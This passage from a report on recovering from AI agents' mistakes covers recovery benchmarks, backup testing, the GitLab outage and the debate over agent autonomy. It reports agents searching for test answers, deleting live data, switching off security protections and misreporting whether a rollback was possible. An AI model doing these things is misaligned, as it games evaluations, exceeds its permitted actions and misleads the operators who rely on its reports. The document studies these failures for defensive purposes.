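If a service doesn't accept idempotency keys, the agent can check the service's records before retrying. In the example, the agent would ask the bank for any payments towards invoice 881 and find the one from 10:01. This check can miss a payment that the bank is still processing, so an agent that finds nothing should wait and check again before it pays.

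### UndoBench: task skill and recovery skill

An agent can be good at a task and still handle an interruption badly. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) measures the two abilities separately, using 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios in eight areas: cloud services, customer records, databases, Git, messaging, payments, storage and support tickets. The main results come from 12 workflows held back for the final test.

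Each trial consists of two runs with the same settings, one without a fault and one with a fault. The recovery score counts only the trials in which the agent succeeded without the fault:

recovery score = trials in which both runs succeeded / trials in which the fault-free run succeeded

An agent that can't do the task at all therefore doesn't lower the recovery score. In the main experiment, the simulated service carries out the agent's request but the confirmation never arrives, as in the payment example. A program then checks the final state and the record of every change. A run fails if it leaves out a required change or makes one twice.

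| Model | Success without a fault | Recovery with plain retries | Recovery with idempotency keys | Trials with duplicates, plain retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, combined | 83.5% | 42.8% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% | 65.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

On the ten workflows that both Llama models could do, the 8B model recovered in 44.5% of trials and the smaller 3B model in 54.2%, with all recovery methods combined. This difference could be due to chance. With only 12 workflows, the estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 21.1% runs from 2.7% to 43.9%. The table is therefore not enough to conclude that the two commercial models are worse at recovery than the small ones.

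The scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. In the plain-retry version, that software sends a request up to three times after any error, whether or not the first attempt worked. A model that would have checked the records before retrying therefore has little chance to do so.

Keys helped less than they might have because only 3 of the 12 simulated services recognised them. On those three, the Llama models recovered every time. Three other services avoided duplicates by other means, such as a database that rejected a repeated change. The remaining six had no protection, and on five of them every trial produced a duplicate.

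Sah and colleagues then made all 12 services recognise keys. The two commercial models' recovery rate rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, and the duplicates disappeared. The models were the same, so a company that wants its agents to recover safely may gain more from changing its services than from buying a better model.

Sah and colleagues found that a journal on the agent's side did little to improve recovery. They tested a restricted version of their undo system that recorded the agent's requests but could not query the services. The Llama models recovered in 43.9% of trials with it, compared with 42.8% with plain retries. The journal showed that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the service had carried it out. After a crash, an undo stack may likewise not show whether the last action needs reversing.

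The timing of the fault made a large difference. On four workflows, Sah and colleagues compared faults at three moments, using the commercial models:

| Moment of the fault | Plain retries | Idempotency keys | Checking the records, then retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 0% | 25.9% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43.1% | 46.0% | 75.0% |

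Retrying is safe if nothing has happened yet. If the change is complete, the agent can find that out by checking the records, and stop. A half-finished change is the hardest to repair because the agent has to work out which parts exist and then finish or remove them. Checking first worked every time on a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service already existed, but it failed on the other three workflows. In one, an interrupted Git command had left behind a lock file, which stopped Git from running until somebody removed it. Sah and colleagues added the check-first method after their main study, so this comparison is more exploratory than the rest.

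### InfraBench: agents repairing live systems

UndoBench uses simulated services and short workflows. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents full administrator rights over real servers and virtual machines and asked them to deploy or repair systems. It tested 18 combinations of agent program and model on 12 tasks, with three attempts at each.

The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, scored 89.2% on average and completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Across all the agents, 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again passed, compared with 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last (for example, after a restart) and 38.9% of the checks on whether the agent had cleaned up. The clean-up figure comes from just two tasks. Even so, an operator who sees a service running again shouldn't assume that the agent has finished the repair.

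Gao and colleagues also audited the commands in the 515 trials for which they had logs. A language model reviewed the commands for dangerous behaviour, and the researchers report 27 flagged commands out of 16,511:

| Type of behaviour | Flagged commands |
|---|---|
| Looking for the tests or their answers | 22 |
| Destroying files | 3 |
| Switching off security protections | 2 |

The three destructive commands occurred during repairs. One deleted live replica data in Cassandra, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Another wiped a server's data so that the server would rejoin the others after a network fault. A wiped server can recover its data only if the other servers have complete copies. If the fault had kept the latest changes from reaching them, the wiped server might have held the only copy of those changes, which would then be lost even if the server rejoined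 successfully.

Gao and colleagues warn that the counts are not a calibrated risk rate, so dividing 27 by 16,511 does not show that 0.16% of agent commands are dangerous. The log coverage was uneven, with all 36 trials logged for some combinations and only one for another. The reviewing model could miss dangerous commands, and the researchers don't have a complete record of the commands it found harmless. A search for test answers also counts the same as the deletion of live data.

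Some agents destroyed the evidence they needed for the repair while diagnosing the fault. One task asked them to recover a database from its write-ahead log, but opening the database in the usual way can trigger an automatic clean-up that discards the log's contents. Thirteen of the 18 combinations damaged recovery evidence through this kind of diagnosis in at least one attempt. An agent or a person should copy the database and its log before running any tool on them.

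### Why recovery attempts fail

Agents often fail to recover because they keep the mistaken belief that caused the problem. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but an agent acted on it in only seven. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty information, so the agents often ran into the same problem again.

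Restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and a restored agent would have repeated it. This may explain why AgentRewind did much worse without the note, which gives the agent a reason to act differently the second time.

These figures need some caution because an AI model, Claude, classified the runs, and Wang and colleagues have not measured how far people would agree with its classifications. They also studied only failed runs, so the figures leave out every case in which an agent noticed a mistake and recovered.

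Until recently, few researchers measured recovery. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that depended on stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. Ding and colleagues describe their counts as estimates, not a census, but they searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so the counts should overstate how common rollback is. Researchers have also found security weaknesses in agent rollback, and the survey includes these among the risks of persistent agents.

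### Whether the agent that caused the damage should run the restore

An operator can reasonably let an agent undo its own work in a sandbox. The agent can return to a checkpoint in moments, a wrong choice does little harm, and the AgentRewind results suggest that agents often choose a useful checkpoint. The operator should store the checkpoints where the agent can't alter or delete them, and block the sandbox's access to live services.

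In production, the agent that caused the damage should not run the restore. The failed runs suggest that it may still hold the belief that led to the mistake. It may also be wrong about the recovery options, as Replit's agent was when it said a rollback was impossible. The InfraBench agents also show that a repair can destroy the data or logs that a restore needs.

To restore data, an agent needs access to the backups and sometimes permission to replace the live database. If it has that access all the time, the backups may no longer be independent copies. Read-only access to the backups would avoid this problem, but the agent could still overwrite good data with the wrong version.

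The agent can still help, because its log of commands may show exactly what it changed and when, as at Wisp. The operator should trust that log more than the agent's report, which was wrong there. A second agent with read-only access could look for the damage and propose a recovery plan. It should start from the logs and the current state of the system, since a summary could repeat the first agent's misunderstanding.

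A separate program should then carry out the plan with its own credentials. Bindschaedler built a system like this for restarting and repairing cloud services. Agents can propose only seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring its previous settings, and each has a defined way to retry, reverse or offset it. A small trusted program checks the proposal, rejects anything outside the affected services, blocks irreversible actions unless a person authorises them, and carries out the rest.

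In simulations, this design reduced the rate at which agents caused harm from 77% to 4%. In experiments on running services, it reduced the rate from 90% to zero. Bindschaedler used GPT-4, an old model, so unrestricted agents may do better today. The seven actions don't include restoring a database. An operator could add an action that restores a backup to a new server, which is easy to reverse because the damaged original stays in place. Replacing the original should remain a separate step that a person approves.

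Waiting for that approval adds little to the downtime when the restore is slow. The shop's 4 TB database takes about five and three-quarter hours to restore, so a ten-minute check by a person adds about 3%. With a fast method such as rewinding a database in place, ten minutes could double the downtime. The operator can save that time by agreeing in advance on who approves a restore and which checks they make.

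## How often restores are tested and how to test them

Agreeing on restore checks in advance helps only if someone has tried them on a real backup. People routinely restore single files but restore whole systems far less often, and many organisations have never practised a whole-system restore.

### What the surveys measured

Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell backup or recovery products. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports a poll by the Danish backup company Keepit, and Keepit (2026) separately counted what its customers actually did with their backups. Quest Software (2026), which sells recovery tools for identity systems (the systems that hold logins and permissions), ran its own poll. Two official sources are also useful, the Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit's *2-Year Summary of Security Controls in Selected State and Local Entities (2024-2025)*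 (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025).

| Source | Who took part | What counted as a test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus Technology, on Keepit's poll | More than 300 IT decision-makers in Europe, the US, Australia and New Zealand | Testing a disaster recovery plan | 32% test monthly |
| Quest Software | 650 IT and security staff worldwide | Testing a recovery plan for identity systems | Under 25% test every six months, and 24% never do |
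| Keepit | Its own customers, during 2025 | A bulk restore in Keepit's product | 9 in 10 enterprises have done one |
| Kansas Legislative Division of Post Audit | 15 state and local bodies | A formal test of backup data | None of the four bodies with serious backup problems had done one |
| Australian Signals Directorate | 180 federal government bodies | A restore during a disaster recovery exercise, along with other backup rules | 67% say they comply |

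These results differ so much mainly because they measure different things. In Keepit's poll, a company that tests every quarter is among the 68% that don't test monthly. Staff can also test a plan by talking it through in a meeting, without restoring anything. Quest's figures probably understate testing of other systems, since in Keepit's data customers test identity systems a quarter as often as office software. The "9 in 10" figure covers only companies that had already bought a backup product, and a single bulk restore may be enough for a company to be counted.

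The vendors also have a commercial interest in the answers. Keepit's press release on its poll, carried by Business Wire, concludes that confidence in recovery comes from regular testing, and Keepit sells a product that customers can test. A low testing rate helps vendors sell such products, so they have reason to choose a demanding threshold such as "monthly". Respondents, by contrast, have reason to overstate their testing, because few IT managers like to admit that they have never tried restoring their backups. It is hard to say which effect is larger. In the same poll, 94% of respondents were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, nearly three times the share that tested monthly.

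Dell's *Resilience Debt* reports that organisations that test recovery at least monthly succeed 55% of the time, compared with 35% for those that test infrequently. Dell sells backup systems too, and the comparison doesn't show that testing caused the difference, because a company with enough skilled staff to test every month would probably recover better anyway.

The Kansas figures come from auditors who examined documents and settings, so they are less likely to be inflated by optimistic answers. Twelve of the 15 bodies had no disaster recovery plan. Ten had never analysed which systems they most needed to restore, and two more had incomplete analyses, so at most three had a full set of recovery objectives to compare a restore with. One body submitted records of tornado and fire drills as evidence of testing. The auditors chose whom to audit partly on past results and concentrated on smaller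 agencies in 2025, so these shares don't apply to governments in general. The figures also don't show how many of the other 11 bodies had tested a restore.

Australia's 67% may be the most useful figure for judging protection against agents. To reach the required level, a government body must test restores and stop privileged accounts, other than those of backup administrators, from changing or deleting backups. It can substitute an equivalent safeguard. The bodies assess themselves, which may inflate the figure, but it excludes those that test restores and break another backup rule. The share fell from 70% in 2022–23 to 59% a year later, which the directorate attributes to a stricter definition of what needs backing up.

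The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* asked 2,112 businesses about their safeguards. It found that 74% back up data to a cloud service and 48% by other means. The published list of 15 safeguards doesn't include restore tests.

An organisation can be familiar with restores and still be unprepared. An audit of six councils in Western Australia found that all six had restored individual files in their daily work, but none had tested its recovery plan, according to iTnews' *WA council found running entire IT infrastructure on one server*. Similarly, 90% of the restores in Keepit's data were downloads of a single file. None of these sources gives the share of organisations that regularly restore a whole production database and check its contents, which is what a company would have to do after an agent deletes one.

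### A finished backup job and a usable restore

Successfully restoring a backup is much stronger evidence that data can be recovered than a report that the backup job finished. Backup software normally produces such reports, and operators often rely on them as evidence that they can recover.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The backup job reports success | The program ended without reporting an error | It copied the wrong database, or an empty one |
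| The file exists and its checksum matches | Nobody has altered the file since the job wrote it | It was incomplete from the start |
| The restore job finishes | The service could decrypt the copy and start a database from it | Tables are missing, or the data is months old |
| The application works on the restored data | The copy is usable for the functions someone tried | Other functions need files or passwords that nobody backed up |

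A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if the contents do. It would not have helped the Railway customer whose only backup was made after the database had been wiped, because that backup was an accurate copy of an empty database.

### GitLab's lost database

GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost about six hours of customers' data on 31 January 2017, although it had set up several kinds of backup. An engineer caused the loss, years before coding agents existed. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why the backups failed.

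That evening, heavy load had broken replication between GitLab's main database and its replica. The main server had discarded log segments before the replica could copy them, and GitLab kept no archive of them, so the engineers had to empty the replica and copy everything again. The copying tool hung without explaining why. At about 23:30 UTC an engineer decided to clear the replica's data directory once more, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, after it had removed around 300 GB.

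| Possible source of a copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to S3 | The bucket was empty |
| Azure disk snapshots | Nobody had turned them on for the database servers |
| Replica | The engineers had already wiped it |
| Daily disk snapshot for the test system | It worked, but it was almost 24 hours old |
| Manual disk snapshot for a load test | It worked, and it was about six hours old |

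The daily export had failed because it used pg_dump 9.2 on a version 9.6 database, which made pg_dump stop with an error. GitLab's software chose the pg_dump version based on the database files on the same machine. The export ran on an application server, which had no database files, so the software defaulted to 9.2.

The scheduler emailed the staff when a job failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the messages because they lacked the authentication that GitLab used for its email. As a result, nobody learned of the failures. Nobody found the empty bucket through a test restore either, because GitLab had never made anyone responsible for testing restores. It had left the Azure snapshots off because it assumed the other backups were sufficient.

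An engineer happened to have taken the manual snapshot at about 17:20 to load fresh data into the test system. Without it, GitLab would have lost nearly a full day of data. Even so, it lost changes to at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. The customers' code survived because GitLab stored it separately.

Copying the data back took about 18 hours because the test system used cheap disks limited to roughly 60 megabits a second, and GitLab had no way to speed them up. The test copy also lacked customers' webhooks (automatic messages to other services), which GitLab removes from test data so that tests can't trigger them. The engineers had to recover the webhooks from another copy of the snapshot. Before reopening the site, they raised every ID counter by 100,000 to keep new records from reusing the IDs of lost ones. A rehearsal would have revealed the slow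 disks and missing webhooks before the outage.

GitLab then planned to automate restore tests and appoint an owner for data durability. It also began taking hourly snapshots and put the age of its newest export on a public dashboard. Unlike the old failure emails, the dashboard doesn't depend on a message arriving. Google's *Data Integrity* chapter similarly recommends testing recovery continuously as part of normal work and raising an alert when the expected sign of success doesn't appear. A broken test, a stopped scheduler or a rejected email would each trigger that alert and prompt someone to investigate.

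### The Challenge Sverige

In October 2026 the Swedish television production *The Challenge Sverige* lost its finished work in a similar way. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the programme director of the broadcaster, TV4, said a backup had failed, and that TV4's investigation blamed human error and found no AI involvement. The newspaper Aftonbladet had reported that the production company, Mastiff, had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the whole edited second series.

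Nobody has published evidence that settles who or what deleted the series, so we can learn little from the case about how often agents delete things. The failed backup is less contentious because TV4 itself described it. Aftonbladet put the loss at hundreds of days of work, according to Euronews' *Entire Swedish reality show season lost weeks before premiere* (2026).

The raw footage survived, but the editors had to cut the series again, and the premiere moved from November into 2027. TV4's programme director said that because the footage survived, there was "no problem" beyond the lost time. An organisation can have a complete copy of its source material but no usable copy of the work made from it. Trying to open the edited series from the backup on another machine would probably have revealed the fault before the deletion. TV4 has not explained how the backup failed or whether anyone had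 tested it.

### A full restore test

The shop from the earlier sections has a 4 TB database, a production account in which its agents work, and a separate backup account that they can't reach. A full test of its backups could go like this:

1. **Choose a recovery point.** The tester picks a backup at random from all those the shop keeps. Always taking last night's copy would never reveal that the older ones are unreadable.
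2. **Restore it somewhere isolated.** The tester uses a third account with no connection to production and blocks outgoing traffic, so that the restored application can't email customers or charge their cards. The tester logs in with credentials that no agent holds.
3. **Check the data.** The tester compares the restored database with figures recorded when the shop made the backup, then runs the application on it.
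4. **Time each stage.** The clock starts when someone asks for the restore, and stops when the application can take an order.
5. **Compare the results with the RPO and RTO.** A restore that produces perfect data too late has failed.
6. **Clean up.** The tester records the result and deletes the restored copy, which contains real customers' details and costs money every day.

The credentials used in step 2 determine what the test can establish. If the tester uses a production administrator's login, the restore may succeed only because that login can read the backups and use their encryption key. After an agent has misused that login, the shop may have revoked it, or the account may be unusable.

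The checks in step 3 need something to compare with. Live figures keep changing, so the backup job should save a short record with each copy, containing the number of rows in each important table, the time of the newest order and the total value of unpaid invoices. The record belongs in the backup account, where an agent can't edit it. For a backup made at 02:00, the checks might be:

| Check | Expected result | Fault it would reveal |
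|---|---|---|
| Count the rows in every important table | The same as in the saved record | A missing or partly copied table |
| Find the newest order | Placed within a minute or so of 02:00 | A job that keeps copying an old replica |
| Add up the unpaid invoices | The same total as in the record | Overwritten amounts in the right number of rows |
| Log in as a test customer and open an old order | The page loads with its pictures | Missing files, settings or passwords |
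| Place a test order | The order gets a new, unused number | A counter that would reuse old numbers |

At 300 orders an hour, the shop takes one about every 12 seconds, so a ten-minute gap before 02:00 would need an explanation. A shop that closes at night would need a different rule. The tester also can't use the saved record to find errors that were already in the live database when the backup ran. Finding those requires comparing several backups or checking a rule that should always hold, such as that no invoice is negative.

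The pictures matter because a database is rarely the whole application. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* requires organisations to test restoring data, applications and settings "to a common point in time". If the shop restores its database from last night and its product pictures from last week, hundreds of new products may have no picture. If it restores the current application on top of a two-month-old database, the application may need columns that the database doesn't have.

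Suppose the timed stages come out as follows:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Find the right people, log in and approve the restore | 25 minutes |
| Copy the data | 4 hours 25 minutes |
| Connect the application and correct its settings | 40 minutes |
| Run the checks | 30 minutes |
| Total | 6 hours |

With an RTO of eight hours, the shop passes with two hours to spare. It can also use the breakdown to decide what to improve. Faster disks would shorten only the copying, while a written list of settings might save half an hour on the other steps. On RDS, the tester should read the important tables in full before stopping the timer.

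The recovery point objective (RPO) needs a separate calculation based on the gap between backups, because a restore test started at a convenient time doesn't measure how much data would be lost if the failure happened at the worst moment.

Cleaning up is also risky because the tester has to delete a database that looks exactly like the production one. Using a credential that works only in the test account removes that risk. At the earlier rate of $0.10 per GB per month, storing the restored copy costs about $13 a day, plus the price of the server.

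### Automating the test

Alexey Grigorev admits to never having fully tested a restore before an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database. Grigorev then set up a nightly test. AWS makes a backup at 2 a.m., and at about 3 a.m. a small program creates a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in the table of email addresses to confirm that the database answers queries. The system then stops the new database, so Grigorev pays only for its storage, and deletes the one from the night before.

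The arrangement is cheap, and it leaves a recent copy that Grigorev can start in an emergency. It would have caught an empty backup like GitLab's. But counting the email addresses doesn't show whether the table of nearly two million homework answers is intact. Grigorev could mostly fix this by adding two queries, one that compares the number of answers with the previous night's count and one that finds the newest answer.

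The nightly job also needs permission to delete databases. A mistake in how it picks yesterday's copy could make it try to delete the production database, which is a good reason to keep deletion protection on for that database. The restored database sits in the same AWS account as the original, so it is not an independent copy.

Larger organisations can use a managed service such as AWS Backup, which can test restores on a schedule the customer sets. The customer chooses which databases and disks to include and whether to restore the newest backup or a random one from a chosen period. AWS carries out the restore, records how long it took and later deletes the restored copy. The customer can also attach a program that queries the restored data and reports whether it passed. Without that program, AWS tests only that the restore job finishes. A company with hundreds of databases may never write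 checks for most of them, so it should start with those it couldn't operate without.

Automated restore tests also don't check whether people can carry out a restore. Grigorev's job runs at 3 a.m. with credentials already in place, but in an emergency someone has to find the password for the backup account, and that person may be on holiday.

### A drill that starts from total loss

A routine restore test starts from a backup known to exist, but after an agent's mistake, a team may first have to find out which backups are left. The team can work this out in advance with a drill that assumes the agent's credential has deleted everything it can reach.

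The shop starts by listing what that credential can delete, directly or indirectly. It can then build a small copy of its set-up in spare accounts, with the same permissions and invented data, and run a script there that tries to delete every resource, backup and key. It should not try the deletions in production. Whatever survives in the copy should also survive in the real system, provided the permissions are the same.

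The two employees who control the backup account then rebuild the shop from what is left. They are not allowed to log in to the production account, open anything stored there or ask AWS for special help. They work from a clean laptop. The drill ends when the rebuilt shop accepts a test order.

Problems outside the database often delay teams testing a restore. The recovery instructions may be on an internal website that ran in the production account, or the only copies of the payment provider's password and the Terraform state file may have been in that account. If the shop's domain settings are also there, customers can't reach the new site until someone changes those settings.

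A failed drill is useful if the team fixes the problems and repeats the drill. The most serious failure would be finding that no backup would survive deletion with the agent's credential. The team would then need to move a copy out of that credential's reach before working further on restore speed.

### What a run of successful tests proves

Suppose every restore has the same unknown chance *p* of failing, and *n* tests in a row succeed. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect run would still happen 5% of the time:

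(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well for larger *n* but is too high for small *n*.

| Schedule, with no failures in a year | Tests | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| Quarterly | 4 | 53% | 75% |
| Monthly | 12 | 22% | 25% |
| Weekly | 52 | 5.6% | 5.8% |
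| Nightly | 365 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The bound is the highest failure rate the tests can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A shop with 12 successful monthly tests may well have a failure rate near zero, but those tests can't rule out a rate of one in five.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble a real emergency. A nightly job that restores the newest backup into the same account with the same script repeats one easy case 365 times a year. It doesn't test restoring a two-month-old copy, using the backup account's encryption key, or having an employee do a restore for the first time, so the upper bound on the chance of failure in each of those cases is still 100%.

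Suppose nine in ten of the shop's emergencies need only the easy restore and one in ten needs the vault in the backup account. If the easy restore fails at most 0.8% of the time and nobody has ever tried the vault, the overall failure rate could be as high as

0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.7%

A year of nightly tests therefore provides little evidence about recovery from the kind of deletion the vault is meant to protect against. In the formula from the opening section, these tests help estimate *q*, the chance of an ordinary backup failure, but not *c*, the chance of a common loss. The total-loss drill helps estimate *c*, though a single drill provides only limited evidence.

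Frequent tests also find faults sooner, which the 3/n rule doesn't account for. Backups often break when something changes, such as a database upgrade, and then stay broken. A nightly test finds the fault within a day, while a monthly one takes 15 days on average and 30 at worst. The shop keeps daily copies for only 14 days. If its backups broke just after a monthly test and an agent deleted everything four weeks later, every daily copy would be bad. The newest good copy would be a weekly one at least four weeks old, and the shop would lose about 200,000 orders.

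The shop could combine a small nightly check with a full restore of a random backup every month and a total-loss drill once or twice a year. The consultancy CRA also recommends restoring a random sample every month to detect silent corruption. An extra full test makes sense after any change to the database version, the encryption keys or the agents' permissions. Visible disasters don't seem to prompt more testing on their own, since Keepit's customers did not test more after the major cloud outages and security incidents of 2025.

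### What the law requires

Several rules require organisations to test restores but let them choose most of the method. The strictest of those described here is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 12 requires them to write down which data they back up and how often, and to test their backup and restore procedures "periodically". A firm that restores data on its own systems must use systems that are physically and logically separate from the original system. After an incident, it must check the restored data, which can include comparing it with other records. Article 11 requires most firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year and after major changes to critical systems.

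The separation rule would prohibit restoring onto the damaged system. It doesn't explicitly prohibit an agent working in production from having credentials that can reach the backups, although a firm could reasonably read it that way alongside the Act's broader security duties.

The shop isn't a financial firm, but it holds personal data, so the General Data Protection Regulation applies if it serves customers in the EU. Article 32 says that, where the risk warrants it, a company should be able to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident and should test its security measures regularly. It doesn't set an interval for the tests.

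Many Australian federal bodies must follow the backup rules described above, which require restore tests during disaster recovery exercises but set no frequency for them. The Kansas auditors recommend testing backups every year. A company that tests annually may satisfy its regulator, but it could go almost a year without noticing that its backups have stopped working.

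## What cannot be restored, and how much authority recovery justifies

Even a backup that passes every restore test contains only data. An agent's mistake can also close a shop, pay a bill or warm up a refrigerator, and restoring the data does little or nothing to undo these effects.

| Harm | Does a restore help? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Usually | An agent drops the orders table |
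| Lost recent writes | Partly | The newest backup lacks the last hour's orders, and the shop rebuilds some of them from card payments |
| Downtime | Only by shortening it | The shop takes no orders during a six-hour restore |
| Messages and payments | No, but a further action may offset them | An agent emails 4,000 customers that their orders are cancelled |
| Leaked data and secrets | No | An agent uploads a file containing the database password to a public repository |
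| Physical effects | No | An agent raises the temperature setting of a vaccine refrigerator, and the vaccines spoil |

One mistake can cause several of these harms. PocketOS got its database back, but too late for the drivers who had arrived to find no record of their bookings. Sending the 4,000 customers a correction is a compensating action, but some will already have bought elsewhere. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't retrieve data that someone has already copied.

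Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the account that made the change must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup meets only the first condition. PocketOS could not restore its newest data without help because only Railway could access the disaster backups.

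Stopping an agent partway can also cause a permanent loss. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, describe an agent that pays a deposit to reserve a rental flat. The letting agency's own agent then demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric ID, so a security monitor ends the task and the tenant forfeits the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should have asked the tenant which loss to accept before ending the task.

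### The argument for wider authority

Some researchers and companies argue that good recovery lets operators give agents more freedom:

1. Agents will sometimes make mistakes.
2. Most operational mistakes are reversible.
3. Reversing them is cheap and reliable.
4. Operators should therefore approve less beforehand and correct more afterwards.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that people struggle to check code before it runs but can often judge its result. Their software, GoEx, carries out an agent's actions and offers two safeguards, undo and damage confinement.

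To undo an action, GoEx looks up a reverse action or asks a language model to write one. It can first test the action and its reverse on a small mock database. It can also hold a database change open as an unfinished transaction until a person accepts or cancels it. Damage confinement is for actions that cannot be undone. For example, a user might let the agent read email but not send it, or accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to their bank account.

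Patil and colleagues acknowledge that people can unsend an email only for a short time, that feedback on an agent's work can arrive late, and that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report. Their most dependable database option is also close to prior approval, because the change becomes permanent only when a person accepts it.

An undo that a model writes may be less dependable than a saved copy. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared the two after changes to an agent's instructions. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original behaviour, while undos written without access to the old instructions scored about 0.16 lower on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers tested only three such undos, which were all similar, and tested them on different tasks from the saved copy. Neither method could reverse what the changed agent had already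 done to users.

Railway says it wants every action to be undoable, and it has extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. But Abdelwahab also wants tokens to have no more access than the task requires, so Railway does not present undo as a replacement for limits on access.

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic opposes rules that would make a person approve every action. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

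The data company Snowflake predicts in *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) that a year later the most successful companies will be those that "gave their agents the most autonomy and slept well" because they had strong recovery. Snowflake sells backups that even an administrator can't delete. Backup vendors profit when companies give agents more authority and buy protection to make up for it, and Anthropic profits when people use its agents more. Strong recovery may still justify more autonomy, but these companies' confidence that it does is weak evidence.

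### Whether the premises hold

Both sides accept that agents make mistakes, but they disagree about how many an operator can reverse. Two counts seem to conflict. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions by an agent), 0.8% appeared irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 (57%) irreversible.

The counts are compatible because Anthropic counted every call, including harmless reads and repeated file edits, while Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however rarely agents use it. Both counts also depend on AI judgments, since Claude classified Anthropic's calls and Waghmare and Sufi drafted their labels with AI help. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels, again with AI suggestions, 75 stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class.

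At Anthropic's rate, an agent that makes 500 calls a day takes an average of four irreversible actions a day. Most of these will be correct, such as sending an email the customer was expecting. The argument depends on the share of mistakes that are irreversible, which neither count measures.

The same action can also be reversible in one place and not in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. So an operator can't tell from an action's name alone whether it is reversible.

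One objection to the claim that reversal is easy and reliable is that people may find the mistake too late. *AI Resilience Part 5*, from HYCU, another backup vendor, describes an agent that wrongly downgrades a sales opportunity. This changes the quarterly forecast, and another program reassigns staff. The sales team notices an hour later, after a colleague has added notes from a customer meeting to the same record. Restoring the old record would erase the notes, while correcting only the record could leave the forecast and the staffing wrong. Supporters of recovery can reply that automatic checks would find the mistake sooner. That would help, but in this example the other programs reacted before any person looked.

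Agents can also act faster than anyone notices, as when one deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Speed matters less for deletions, because an independent backup can restore 50,000 files as well as five. It matters more for actions that can't be undone, such as sending emails. An agent that sends 20 emails a second reaches all 4,000 of a company's customers in 200 seconds. If the agent is limited to one email a minute, only about 60 customers have been emailed when an employee notices an hour later.

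Small mistakes mixed with valid work are harder to reverse than one large deletion. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then made a valid change to it. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the valid change in all eight tests. A merge that compared the original with both later versions removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the changes were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, the agent and the other writer had changed the same line, and the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

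Finding the mistakes can also take as long as the review the operator skipped. Suppose an agent edits 200 customer records in a week and gets ten wrong. If nobody knows which ten, someone has to check all 200. At three minutes each, that takes ten hours, whether before or after the edits. Correcting afterwards saves time only if the mistakes are easy to spot or the agent rarely makes any.

People may also rely on restores that nobody has tried. Wunder, Wash and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Resilience*, surveyed 1,423 people in Germany, the UK and the US, 656 of whom had lost data. Of those, 42% recovered using backups, but more than half of this group had outdated or incomplete backups. At most about a fifth of the people who lost data therefore had a complete, current backup to recover from. The survey covered people's own devices. A company can do better by testing its restores, though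 the polls suggest that many rarely do.

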